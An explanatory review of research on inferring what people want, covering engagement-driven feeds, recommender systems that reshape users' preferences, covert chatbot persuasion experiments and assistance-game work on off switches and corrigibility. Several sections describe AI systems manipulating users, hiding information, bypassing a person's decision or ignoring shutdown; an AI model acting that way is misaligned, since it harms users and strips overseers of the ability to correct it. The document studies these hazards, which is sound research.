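Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared engagement with stated preference post by post. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users in the United States and collected two sets of posts for each: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the person followed. Participants saw both sets in random order and answered questions about every post, including whether they wanted to see more like it. The table shows how the algorithm's selection differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the answers vary. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.8 a large one.

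| Readers' answers | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger (political posts only) | +0.75 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see posts like this (political posts only) | −0.18 |

Engagement was some evidence of what people wanted, because they liked the algorithm's selection slightly better overall. For political posts, however, a simple list of the latest ones suited them better than a selection based on their past behaviour.

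Milli and colleagues also examined what a feed would contain if it showed each person the ten posts they rated highest. This selection was less angry and less partisan. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Giving people what they say they want may therefore do little for mutual understanding, though there were only about twenty posts per person to choose from. The participants were also younger than Twitter users overall and more often Democrats, and judging posts in a survey isn't the same as scrolling past them.

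Later evidence from X suggests why engagement misleads. *Social media algorithms on X promote content that conflicts with your values* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* which found that the feed favours posts at odds with users' values, possibly because users reply to posts they dislike. According to a Chinese news report on the same study, *斯坦福大学研究：X平台算法会优先推送“煽动愤怒情绪”的内容* (IT之家, 2026), 715 American users let a browser extension record their feeds and filled in a questionnaire about their values. The report adds that X's former head of product says the platform has since cut such recommendations by a factor of ten. A furious reply shows that a post got someone's attention, but it is little evidence of whether they were glad to see it.

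For *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Stalinski ran a six-week field experiment that hid toxic posts from users of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. The users spent less time on those sites, saw fewer advertisements and moved some of their activity to other platforms. A separate survey experiment found that toxic posts make people curious. A platform that judges what users want by how long they stay would conclude that they want toxicity, and perhaps some do. But platforms may be able to reduce harm without losing engagement. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2026) tested alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit and report less polarisation with no loss of engagement.

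Inference from behaviour can also benefit people. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) cites a large field experiment by Donnelly and colleagues, who estimated that personalised rankings left consumers substantially better off than a list of bestsellers did, although the gains were uneven. Economists usually estimate such gains from choices, so the result depends on the assumption that people choose what they want. This assumption is more plausible when someone is comparing products than when they are in the middle of an argument.

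### Long visits, happy or otherwise

A party guest eats nearly all the crisps. The host concludes that the guest loves crisps and refills the bowl, but the guest was hoping somebody would take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) model this mistake mathematically in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. In their model, a platform aims only to make its users happy but can observe only how long they stay.

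Each user in the model has an impulsive self and a planning self. While the planning self is interested, an item is worth v to it on average, and it gives up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the planning self stays interested with probability q. Each item also has a probability p of hooking the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one without deciding anything. Once the planning self has had enough, the user remains only as long as the hooks hold, and loses W on each further item. The expected results of a visit are

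items consumed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

and a user who expects a negative value doesn't visit at all. With v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, they come to:

| Chance that an item hooks the user (p) | Items per visit | Value of the visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 19 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

As the platform makes its content more moreish, visits get longer until users abruptly quit. Suppose it had instead left p at zero and found content that holds the planning self's interest for longer, with q at about 0.947. Visits would again have grown to 19 items, but each visit would have been worth 19 to the user instead of 1. The platform can't distinguish these two cases by the length of visits, however many it records.

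Moreish content isn't always bad for people in this model. If the items that hook users are also better, the value of a visit can rise with its length up to a point and then fall. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms use even small amounts of other data to find that point. They also take the planning self's preferences to be the real ones. This normative assumption seems fair for crisps, but it would also make it a mistake to abandon one's plans for an unexpectedly good conversation.

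### Preferences that change under observation

People's preferences also change, sometimes because they are still finding out what they like. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that this can help an observer. Suppose each of two buttons gives an apple or a banana with equal probability. A person who knows the odds has no reason to favour either button, so their presses reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. But if a person who is still learning gets an apple and presses the same button again, they probably like apples. The observer has to know that the person is learning, however. In a small grid world with 25 possible reward functions, an observer that wrongly assumed fixed behaviour watched 181 attempts and still gave the true reward function a probability barely above the 4% expected by chance. Allowing for learning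 usually fixed the problem, even when some details of the assumed learning process were wrong.

What the observer does with its inferences can also change people's preferences and behaviour. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from ranked feeds which messages spread, and that this gradually changes what there is to read. Stalinski's experiment fits this account, since users who saw less toxicity also wrote less of it. The algorithm had affected even Milli and colleagues' chronological feeds, because it had helped to determine whom people followed.

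Carroll and colleagues extended the Markov decision process to cover such cases by adding a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which the machine's actions can change, and a separate reward function R_θ for each state of mind. In one example, an AI system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. In his original state of mind, Bob assigns +10 to each step at which the system leaves him alone and −100 to each step at which it shows him a conspiracy theory. Once he has seen one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and assigns +100 to seeing more and −100 to being left alone. He returns to his original state of mind if the system stops. The total reward over ten steps depends on which of Bob's two reward functions is used to calculate it.

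| What the system does | Bob as he is at each step | Original Bob | Bob the conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always shows conspiracy theories | +800 | −1,000 | +1,000 |
| Always leaves him alone | +100 | +100 | −1,000 |

A recommender system that learns by trial and error to maximise clicks over time effectively adds up the rewards in the first column of figures, because each click comes from the user as they are at that moment. It will convert Bob whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. Nobody has to intend this, and the system needs no concept of persuasion, because Bob's state of mind is another part of the environment that affects future rewards. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version for cases with two states of mind where the change is irreversible. If the changed person can give a higher average reward than the original one ever could, a system that plans far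 enough ahead will change them.

A system designed to follow Bob's initial preferences would leave him alone, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist when it started, it would keep him one. Making the system short-sighted removes its incentive to convert him but gives it an incentive to use clickbait, which gets clicks now but reduces trust later. Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives, and each either led to questionable influence or was too cautious to be much use. The most cautious one allows an action plan only if every possible version of the person would prefer it to having no AI system at all, which in Bob's case means the system can only do nothing.

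Avoiding all influence would also be a mistake, because people go to teachers and therapists to be changed. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can urge her to exercise, which she doesn't want, but once she is up and energetic she is glad of the nudge and wants more of them. Her reward functions have exactly the same numbers as Bob's. Most people would approve of nudging Diana and object to converting Bob, so an observer could infer every reward function correctly and still not know which influence is acceptable.

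### How far a chatbot can move opinion

Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, says in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that persuasion and manipulation differ in their methods. Persuasion gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, he says, while manipulation avoids this scrutiny by deceiving them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems beat championship debaters at open persuasion and raised nearly three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers.

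Hidden persuasion has proved much weaker in ordinary use. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Other users had an unmodified chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero. On a broader measure of opinion, the shift was 0.034 standard deviations, just large enough to be statistically significant. The single open conversation moved support by 21 percentage points.

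The chatbot rarely had a chance to argue its case. Basic income came up in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the users who were meant to hear the arguments never did, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the site. The lack of chances wasn't the whole explanation, though, because users whose habits gave the chatbot more than twice as many were no more persuaded. Some users also sensed that it was trying to persuade them. They rated it as slightly more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

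This is reassuring about one kind of influence, in which a company quietly adds an opinion to a general assistant's instructions. It is weaker evidence about a system like Bob's, which selects everything the user sees and learns from the results which selections change people. The experiment also does not fit neatly into Simon's distinction, because the chatbot gave reasons that anyone could inspect but hid the fact that it had been told to give them.

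### Watching as a choice about people

A record of someone's behaviour can reveal things they never chose to tell anyone. In 2013 Michal Kosinski and colleagues used the pages that people had "liked" on Facebook to distinguish Democrats from Republicans in 85% of cases, and gay from heterosexual men in 88%. Removing names gives limited protection. In the same year, Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95% of the people in the phone records of 1.5 million. A few weeks of a commuter's trips contain far more than four such points. The better an observer is at inferring preferences, the more it learns that people may have wanted to keep private, and someone who agrees to share their location hasn't obviously agreed to that.

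Asking for consent changes who is in the data. Stray and colleagues had 17,095 people install a browser extension that could record and rearrange their feeds, and only 9,386 kept it for a week. People may have removed it for many reasons, but if those who mind being watched tend to leave, the observer will mostly learn the preferences of people who don't mind. Consent can also be incomplete. Velez and colleagues' participants knew that they were in a study and might come across persuasive material, but they couldn't be told what their chatbot was instructed to do, because knowing would have changed what the experiment measured.

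People may also behave differently when they know that someone is watching. The best-known evidence for this, from the Hawthorne electrical works near Chicago in the 1920s, is weak. Output there is said to have risen whenever researchers changed the lighting, because the workers were responding to the attention. Steven Levitt and John List re-analysed the original data in 2011 and found little sign of so dramatic a pattern, with only hints of a subtler one. A stronger reason to expect a change is that people can gain from it. If Harriet learns that a hotel is studying her bookings to find the most she will pay for a quiet room, it is in her interest to turn down a few that she wants. Her choices are then partly an attempt to influence the price, and a behavioural model that treats them as simple choices between rooms will underestimate how much she values quiet.

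Secret observation avoids this distortion, but only by denying people the chance to object. The dilemma is mildest when the observer only needs to predict how people behave in general. A camera on a motorway bridge can discard number plates and still record how drivers respond to a merging car. But an observer has to recognise the same driver among different drivers to separate that person's altruism from their dislike of close traffic, and a machine meant to serve Harriet has to tell her apart from the other guests.

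## What communication adds to observation

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argue in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a machine meant to help people should do more than watch them. Someone who makes coffee efficiently, for example, teaches it poorly. They don't show where the spare beans are, because they don't need any that day, or how to fix a problem, because nothing goes wrong. The person could instead explain the steps and point out the spare beans. The machine could ask what the button with the steam symbol does, or make an undrinkable cup and let the person correct it. IRL allows none of this, because it assumes that the person acts as if no machine were there.

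Communication takes time from what a person would otherwise be doing, because they have to explain, demonstrate or answer questions. Arora and Doshi valued observation for avoiding this interference. But communication lets the machine learn things that no recording contains.

### A game with a shared reward

An assistance game, which the 2016 paper calls cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), has two players, a person and a machine. It extends the Markov decision process from the first section and consists of:

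- a set of states S, and a set of actions for each player;
- a transition function T(s′|s,h,m), where h is the person's action and m the machine's;
- a set Θ of possible values for a reward parameter θ, and a reward function R(s,h,m;θ);
- a probability distribution P₀(s₀,θ) over the starting state and the parameter;
- a discount factor γ.

The game begins with a starting state and a value of θ drawn from P₀. Both players know P₀, but only the person sees θ, which might be the weight they put on a quiet room. At each step both players see the state and act, and afterwards they see each other's actions. They receive the same reward, and the best pair of policies maximises its expected discounted sum. Both do better when the machine knows θ, so the person has an incentive to teach it and the machine has an incentive to learn it.

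Games in which two players hold different information are usually very hard to solve, because each has to reason about what the other has seen. In this one, the only private information is θ, which never changes, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can replace the two players with an imaginary coordinator who sees everything except θ. At each step, the coordinator gives the machine an action and gives the person a rule that covers every possible θ, such as "take the back room if you like quiet and the front room if you like light". The coordinator's problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) with |S| × |Θ| states, a single-agent problem in which the agent cannot see part of the state and acts on its beliefs about that part. The machine can therefore play perfectly without remembering the whole history, if it tracks the current state and its probabilities for θ.

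The reduced problem is still hard. If the person has three actions and θ has ten possible values, the coordinator must choose among 3¹⁰ = 59,049 rules for the person at every step. The reduction also assumes that the two players have agreed on their policies in advance, which people do not do with a machine they have just bought.

### Paperclips and staples

A small game from the same paper shows why acting well differs from teaching well. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple 1 − θ, where θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The person goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The machine then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

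A person who ignored the machine would make two of whichever item they preferred, and one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. A machine that expects this and sees two staples will conclude that θ is below 0.5, take the average of 0.25 and make 90 staples. This is a mistake for somebody with θ = 0.49, who values the two items almost equally and would rather have 50 of each.

| Person with θ = 0.49 makes | Worth | Machine then makes | Worth | Total |
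|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 on their own turn and gains 4.10 on the machine's. In general, two staples lead to a total of 92(1 − θ), two paperclips to 92θ and one of each to 51, so one of each is best when θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. A person who acts optimally alone would send this signal only at θ = 0.5.

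The benefit of teaching is concentrated in the 11% of possible people who fall in that range. Averaged over everybody, teaching adds 0.27 to a total of 69.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tested teaching on a simulated grid with areas of higher and lower reward. A simulated person steered for the first half of the time, and the machine, which used maximum-entropy IRL, then acted alone from a random starting point. One version of the person went straight to the highest reward and stayed there, so the machine learned where the peak was but little else. The other version chose the path τ that maximised

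θ·φ(τ) − η‖φ(θ) − φ(τ)‖²

The first term is the reward along the path. The second penalises paths whose feature counts, φ(τ), differ from those the machine would expect of a person with that θ. η sets the balance between the two terms. This person visited both areas of high reward.

The researchers drew 500 sets of reward weights at random and tested versions with three and ten features. The instructive path led to better results on all three measures, including how much reward the machine lost by acting on its estimate. The difference was highly statistically significant (F above 962, p below 0.0001), although an F statistic doesn't measure how large the difference in reward was. The teachers were also programs designed around how the machine learns, an advantage few human teachers have.

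The machine learned best when it modelled its teacher as moderately reliable. It learned nothing from the path if it modelled the teacher's behaviour as random. If it modelled the teacher as perfect, many reward functions predicted the same path, so the teacher could not signal which one was right.

### Treating an action as a message

In that experiment the person adapted to the machine, but the machine still interpreted every path as if the person were alone. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. A person and a robot are building a shape from four blocks, and two blocks are already stacked. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. The person places the third block and the robot places the last.

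Suppose the person wants the wide shape, but the robot starts out 80% sure they want the tall one. The person puts a block at the side. Someone working alone would always do this when building the wide shape, but only half the time when building the tall one, because its two blocks can go in either order. The odds of the wide shape therefore rise from 1:4 to 1:2, a probability of one third. The robot still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top. If the person had put their block on top instead, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape and completed it.

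The person therefore gets the wrong shape whatever they do. If b is the robot's starting probability for the wide shape, a block placed at the side raises that probability only to 2b/(1 + b), which is less than a half whenever b is below one third. Modelling the person as more rational wouldn't raise this limit, because the calculation already assumes perfect rationality.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac overcome this limit by assuming that the person anticipates such a robot and that the robot expects them to. Someone who wants the tall shape then has a reason to put their block on top, because that leaves the robot in no doubt, so only someone who wants the wide shape has a reason to start at the side. A robot that reasons this way treats a block at the side as proof of the wide shape, whatever it believed before, and finishes the job correctly.

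The robot can be certain only if the person is perfectly rational. Their formulas can be applied to a robot that starts with a 20% probability for the wide shape and whose own β is set to 1 in the person's calculations. A block at the side then raises that probability to 31% if the person's β is 1, to 71% if it is 5 and to 95% if it is 10. At 31%, the robot still builds what it would have built anyway. A person who wants the tall shape but starts at the side out of habit would also mislead it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac acknowledge earlier criticism that such robots rely more heavily on the person actually teaching. They reply that the robot at least responds more to what people do, which gives people more control over the result. Unlike the paperclip game, the games covered by their proof have a separate signal for every goal, and signalling doesn't reduce the reward.

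### Asking, waiting and offering a choice

A machine can also get information by announcing what it means to do and waiting. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, give it three options. It can act at once, which is worth U to the person, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and let the person either allow it or switch the machine off. The machine is uncertain about U, but a rational person allows the action only if U is positive. Compared with the better of the other two options, waiting gains

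min{E[U | U > 0]·P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0]·P(U < 0)}

which is never negative. For Robbie, the robot that might book Harriet an expensive hotel room, the two terms are 18 and 8, so waiting gains 8. This is the argument that uncertainty makes a machine accept correction. If Harriet stops the booking, Robbie has learned that it would have made her worse off, and by its own objective it is better to have been stopped.

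People sometimes press the wrong button. If Harriet gave the wrong answer with probability e, asking her would be worth 18 − 26e to Robbie, against 10 for booking at once, so Robbie should ask if she is wrong less than 31% of the time. If Robbie is more confident and puts the room's value between −5 and +25, the average is still 10, but asking gains at most 0.42, and Robbie should book without asking if Harriet is wrong more than 4% of the time. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also concludes that a robot has less reason to defer if it is very certain what somebody wants and knows them to be irrational. In some cases people would want the robot not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer its passenger an off switch.

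Each question also takes up Harriet's time. With the narrower range, even a perfect answer isn't worth an interruption that is worse for her than losing 0.42. Offering her several rooms at once makes better use of an interruption, but only up to a point. If every room is independently worth between −40 and +60 to her, and she can still refuse them all, a single offer is worth 18, a choice of two 28.8 and a choice of three 35.6. If considering each room is as bad for her as losing 8, it is worth showing her two rooms but not three, because the third adds only 6.8.

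In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making a machine more uncertain than its evidence justified made it more willing to defer but reduced the value it produced. The loss was greater when the machine had more actions to choose from, because it then had trouble working out which one to propose.

### When the machine's model is wrong

All this assumes that the true value of U is among the possibilities the machine considers. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a machine that can disobey orders. If its model is right and the person sometimes gives bad orders, the machine can do better by working out what the person wants than by always obeying. If the model leaves out something the person cares about, the machine obeys less than it should, and blind obedience may be better.

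Suppose a machine assumes Harriet cares only about price and quiet. Three rooms cost £80, £100 and £120 and score 1, 2 and 3 for quiet. Harriet asks for the middle one because it is on the ground floor. If a point of quiet is worth more than £20 to her, the machine predicts she will want the most expensive room, and if it is worth less, the cheapest. The middle room is never the single best choice, so the machine will treat her request as a mistake and probably book another room.

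Irrelevant extra features did much less harm in Milli and colleagues' simulations. They made the machine more obedient, but it still did better than a blindly obedient one. The paper therefore recommends models with too many features over models with too few. It also proposes a test in which the machine obeys the first ten orders regardless and checks, for each one, whether a model fitted to that order alone would have led it to obey. With the right features, it nearly always would. If it often wouldn't, as with Harriet's middle room, the model is missing a feature and the machine should go on obeying.

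*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a worse error. A machine can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability and only the person knows which. There is a 10% chance that a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus. The faulty machine values the risky action at 2 or 54, so it always takes it. Telling the machine that θ is 1 makes matters worse, because it then values the risky action at 54, when the person will get −50. The sign is wrong and θ is 1 in 5% of games, which loses an average of 2.5 across all games, more than the other cases can earn. An off switch doesn't help if the machine is free to ignore it.

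The machine in this example is suitably uncertain about θ, but it is certain of an incorrect formula connecting θ to what the person wants. Carey shows that the person can do well again, with an expected value of 0.9, if engineers hard-wire the machine to shut down on command. The problem returns if the machine can avoid the situations in which the command works. Carey concludes that people should be able to rely on one small, carefully checked component for shutdown, without trusting the machine's whole model of their values.

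A machine that has learned all it can from people has no further reason to defer to them, which AI safety researchers call the problem of fully updated deference. This may do no harm if the machine has learned the right preferences. If its model was wrong from the start, more evidence can make it confidently wrong, and it may dismiss any protest as human error. Uncertainty is therefore a good reason to expect early deference from a machine with a broad and roughly correct model, but it doesn't replace an off switch. *The Off-Switch Game* also models only one round. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* points out that a machine that expects further rounds loses the chance to learn and act in them if somebody turns it off.

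### When each side knows something different

Even with a correct model and a perfectly rational person, a machine may do better by not waiting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant with code for deleting files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the older or the newer kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

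| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, without being able to say which code it has, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average result of 1. If the assistant asks only when it has newer code and runs older code without asking, the average rises to 1.75. This is the best the two can do, and it requires the assistant to bypass the person half the time.

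If the assistant could say which code it had, the person could make every decision and the average would be 2. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant that can communicate everything it has observed can always leave the decision to a rational person. Partial improvements are less dependable, because in some games giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited message, makes the assistant wait less often.

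*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) proves that an assistant can have a reason to hide information from a person even when it shares the person's goals completely. Suppose Harriet can see that room A is quiet and room B has a view, while the assistant knows that A has a view as well. If it tells her, she will take A whatever her tastes. If it doesn't, her choice reveals whether she cares more about quiet or views, which could improve many later bookings. The paper shows that this reason disappears if she can tell the assistant her preferences. A second reason can remain, because a person who chooses by the Boltzmann rule may make more mistakes when they have more information to consider.

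### From twenty goals to 10⁴⁰⁰

Researchers had long tried assistance games only on very small problems, with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) applied them to Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, where an assistant has to help a person build a house without seeing the person's plan. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. If they were all equally likely, identifying one would take at least 1,329 yes-or-no answers, whereas a simulated builder working alone placed or broke about 200 blocks. The assistant can manage with much less information because real houses have floors, walls and roofs, and a builder's first few blocks rule out most of the alternatives.

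A standard learning algorithm failed at this task. Most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the plan from deciding what to do. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each place and what the person will do next, and a search program uses those predictions to compare possible actions. With this assistant, the simulated builder took 158 actions instead of 200, and the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%.

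Real players rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert helper and 4.0 for the human expert. With its help, they also needed significantly fewer actions than when they built alone. The assistant learned from corrections without any special instruction. For example, after it built some walls too high, a player removed one block and the assistant removed the other extra blocks.

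The assistant could learn this only by practising with a model of a human builder. Models that only tried to maximise reward predicted people badly and built much faster than people do. The best assistants practised with a model that combined planning with imitation of five people, recorded over 18 sessions. During training, the assistant could also compare its guesses with the real plan, but nobody has a set of correct answers for what people want from a career or a city.

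*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithms with a proven guarantee for a person and a machine that meet repeatedly and have to develop their own code for communicating. Even with ten possible preferences and five actions for each player, there are 5¹⁵, or about 30 billion, pairs of policies. In the long run, the algorithms achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best fixed pair's reward. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption in complexity theory is false.

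Progress towards that 63% can be slow. The guaranteed average shortfall shrinks roughly with the fourth root of the number of rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds, or 100 times as many if the two players start with a shared codebook. The person, like the machine, has to follow an algorithm, and the machine sees how much reward each round produced, which real users seldom report.

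### Assistants in use

Emmons and colleagues regard reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains chatbots on people's comparisons of answers, as one way of solving an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues stress that raters can be fooled, so a model may learn to look helpful instead of being helpful. They also point out that raters usually judge one reply at a time, so a clarifying question gets little credit for the better answer it makes possible later.

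Autocomplete tools such as the original GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types, infer what someone wants from their use of a computer. They can't ask when the task is ambiguous, and predicting someone's next action is a limited way to help because they were about to take it anyway. Laidlaw and colleagues built a similar tool for Minecraft that acted only when it was confident of the builder's next move. It saved a simulated builder 5 actions out of 245, while the assistant trained on the assistance game saved 66.

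The team suggests training chatbots in the same way. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. Training would then reward early questions that led to a better result. For programming, the hidden task could be a set of tests, which would reward the assistant for fixing bugs the user hadn't noticed. The training would still depend on how well the simulated users resemble real ones.

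### Words need interpreting too

Communication can quickly resolve some of the ambiguities that observation leaves. The commuter can say whether they mind paying tolls, and the chess player can say whether they meant to lose the queen. One honest answer would reveal whether somebody who always takes the first of two options prefers it or likes both equally, whereas Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that watching them may never reveal this.

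But an answer is also behaviour. Christiano's table of everything a person would do already included their replies to questions, and the proof that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from mistakes applies to those replies too. If Harriet says that any room is fine, she may mean it, or she may be tired or polite. To decide, the machine needs a model of how her preferences affect what she says, just as it needed one for her actions. In the block-building game, after the same block was placed at the side, one robot gave the wide shape a one-in-three chance and the other treated it as certain, because they made different assumptions about the person.

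Assistance games also assume that θ exists. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that being unsure which utility function a person has is different from being unsure whether they have one. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' emigrant, choosing between democracy at home and security abroad, might tell a machine that the two can't be compared. A machine built to estimate θ would treat this complete answer as missing data, and ask again or use an average instead.
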